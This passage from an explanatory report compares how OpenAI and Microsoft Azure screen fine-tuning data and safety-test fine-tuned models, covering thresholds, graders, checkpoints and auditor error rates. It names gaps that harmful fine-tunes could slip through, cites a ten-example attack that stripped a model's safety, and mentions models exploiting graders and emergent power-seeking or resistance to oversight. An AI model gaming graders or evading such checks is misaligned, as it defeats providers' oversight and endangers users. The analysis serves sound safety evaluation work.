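4. **Checkpoints (no classifier described).** OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each pass over the data and keeps the last three. This job produced checkpoints at steps 873 and 1,746.
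5. **Safety test (a judge scores the model's behaviour).** OpenAI started evaluating the new model as soon as training ended. In this job the evaluation hit an internal error, and after three retries the whole job failed.
6. **Release.** If a model passes, the customer receives its ID and can start sending it requests.

Both checkpoints appear in the log at 16:18:34, the same second as the finished model. OpenAI also tells customers to wait until a job has succeeded before opening its checkpoints. Customers therefore couldn't use the checkpoints to stop a supervised run that was becoming unsafe, although they could go back to an earlier checkpoint afterwards.

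The failure in step 5 is mildly reassuring because OpenAI withheld a model whose safety test had not finished, even though the fault was apparently in the test.

### Screening the training data

OpenAI has screened customers' data since it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* names two classifiers: the Moderation API, a harm classifier that outside developers can also use, and a system powered by GPT-4.

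According to OpenAI's more recent *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, screening starts when the customer creates a job, not when they upload the file, and covers both the training set and the test set. Once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without waiting. The approval thus applies to the file regardless of which model or settings the customer uses. This matters because Guo and colleagues found that the same training examples can do very different amounts of damage depending on which weights are allowed to change.

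In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer quotes the rejection message, which lists two possible reasons. One is that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". This suggests a limit on the number or share of bad examples, but the message doesn't specify it. The customer had already run every example through the Moderation API with no flags, so the screening probably involves more than that classifier with its usual settings.

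Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar check for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Before training, Azure checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity level, the job fails. The customer gets a list of the categories and pays nothing. Customers can't change the severity level.

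That rule can block legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Ayala (2025) asked Microsoft's support forum about a job that had failed because of violence in the validation file, with a count of 70. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier and considered these examples essential. It already had permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but Microsoft keeps the fine-tuning checks separate from those filters. A classifier needs violent text to learn to recognise violence, and a screen that checks only the text cannot account for its purpose.

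### Testing the finished model

Testing the finished model is the more informative check, because it measures what the model does after training. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. The two services compare as follows, with Microsoft's column based on its page for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4:

| | OpenAI | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|
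| Harm categories | 13 | 4, the same as for the data |
| Pass threshold | Fixed for each category, no number given | Fixed, no number given |
| If the model fails | OpenAI blocks deployment | Microsoft blocks deployment and doesn't charge for the training |
| What the customer learns | Results by category | Which categories failed |
| What the service keeps | Not specified | Only "deployable" or "not deployable" |

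OpenAI doesn't explain how it decides that an answer has failed. Microsoft has a simulated user converse with the fine-tuned model and scores the replies with Azure's built-in safety metrics. In a separate description of Azure's safety evaluations, Microsoft uses one GPT-4o model to generate adversarial test prompts and another to label the severity of the answers. If the fine-tuning check works the same way, a general-purpose language model serves as the guard classifier, and its errors will depend on how well it recognises each kind of harm.

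Each test can find only the kinds of harm its categories cover. OpenAI's list includes "illicit", which covers advice on committing crimes such as shoplifting. Microsoft's four categories have no equivalent, so a model that had started helping with fraud or malware could pass Microsoft's test unless its answers also contained something like violence or hate. Neither list has a category for power-seeking or resistance to oversight, which are typical signs of emergent misalignment. OpenAI's "advice" and "propaganda" categories might catch some answers that show these signs, but OpenAI defines both by reference to its own policies.

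A fixed threshold can also miss safety loss, because it applies only to the fine-tuned model's score. Suppose the limit in one category is 5% and the original model fails 0.5% of the tests. A fine-tuned model that fails 4% now fails eight times as often and still passes. To detect the change, the customer would need both models' scores on the same prompts, but Azure gives no score with its "deployable" verdict.

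Chance also affects the results, particularly with 13 categories. Suppose each category has 100 independent test prompts, the judge makes no mistakes, and a model fails a category if it gives six or more harmful answers.

- A model with a true harmful rate of 2% in every category would pass any one of them 98.5% of the time. It would fail at least one of the 13 about 18% of the time.
- A model with a true rate of 8% in a single category would still pass that category about 18% of the time.

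These numbers are invented because OpenAI does not publish its thresholds or the number of prompts. If it published both, a customer could work out whether a failure near the limit was likely to be noise.

In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports that a model failed OpenAI's tests even though the same data, settings and random seed had earlier produced a model that passed. The data paired questions about data analysis with plans for answering them. A reply says that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem, which suggests that the fault was in the test and not in the developer's data.

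### Whether any score changes the training

In supervised fine-tuning, the documented checks happen before and after training. The model is trained on the customer's examples, and neither company mentions a loss weight or KL penalty that depends on a guard.

Reinforcement fine-tuning comes closer, because a score does determine every update. The customer writes the function that produces this score, which OpenAI calls a grader. The grader can reward safety, and one type of grader uses a second language model to score each answer. A customer could therefore build a guard into the reward, but OpenAI doesn't require it.

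A customer who did so would have to choose the weights carefully. OpenAI's own example, about a company's security policies, averages two grades equally. Suppose a customer used the same weights for usefulness and safety:

reward = 0.5 × usefulness + 0.5 × safety

A useful but harmful answer scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A safe refusal that doesn't help the user scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Because the rewards are equal, training doesn't favor the refusal. If safety had a weight of 0.7, the refusal would score 0.7 and the harmful answer 0.3. OpenAI also warns that a model can learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses. The same risk arises when a probe or lie detector becomes the training target.

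The grader also affects which checkpoints are kept. OpenAI keeps the three with the highest reward on the validation set. If the grader ignores safety, an unsafe checkpoint that does the task slightly better will replace a safe one.

OpenAI describes one safety test during a run. When a customer pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job, OpenAI saves a snapshot of the model and screens it before making it available. The customer can then test the snapshot and decide whether to resume training. This gives customers most of the checkpoint procedure that researchers have tried mainly on finished runs. However, the customer has to choose when to pause, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a job can resume if its snapshot fails the screening.

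On Azure, Microsoft shows customers the prompts, answers and grades at each checkpoint while reinforcement fine-tuning is running. Microsoft presents this as a way to avoid wasting time and money on a badly chosen grader. The grades measure whatever the customer specified, so they would reveal a loss of safety only if the grader tests for safety.

OpenAI's and Microsoft's written policies leave it to customers to correct safety loss. After a failed test, OpenAI suggests using the category results to decide what training data to add, and Microsoft tells customers to review the data and resubmit the job.

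### How well the checks work

Without published error rates, the best evidence comes from outside researchers, and some of it is old. Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 used OpenAI's public service, which was already screening data. The announcement of that screening doesn't mention testing the finished model. A model as harmful as the one the attack produced would very probably fail the kind of test OpenAI describes today, so the result is better evidence about data screening than about the current service as a whole.

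*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested an automated auditor on fine-tuning jobs, including deliberately harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the auditor detected a little over half of the harmful jobs. It was worse at detecting subtle, unintended safety loss.

The rarer attacks are, the harder it is for a provider to act on such an auditor's flags. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the auditor would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 100 legitimate jobs. Blocking every flagged job would turn away nearly 20 legitimate jobs for each malicious one, so a person would have to review the flags. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft reports how many jobs its checks reject or how many of those rejections are mistakes.

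Microsoft also screens the prompts sent to deployed models and the answers they return, and blocks anything above a severity threshold that customers can adjust. This can stop a harmful answer from reaching a user even if the model wrongly passed its safety test. The filter doesn't make the model safer, and harmful answers it misses still reach the user.

OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations of a fine-tuned model in addition to OpenAI's safety tests. Its evaluation platform is due to close on November 30, 2026, more than a month before the last fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI directs customers to a separate tool, Promptfoo.
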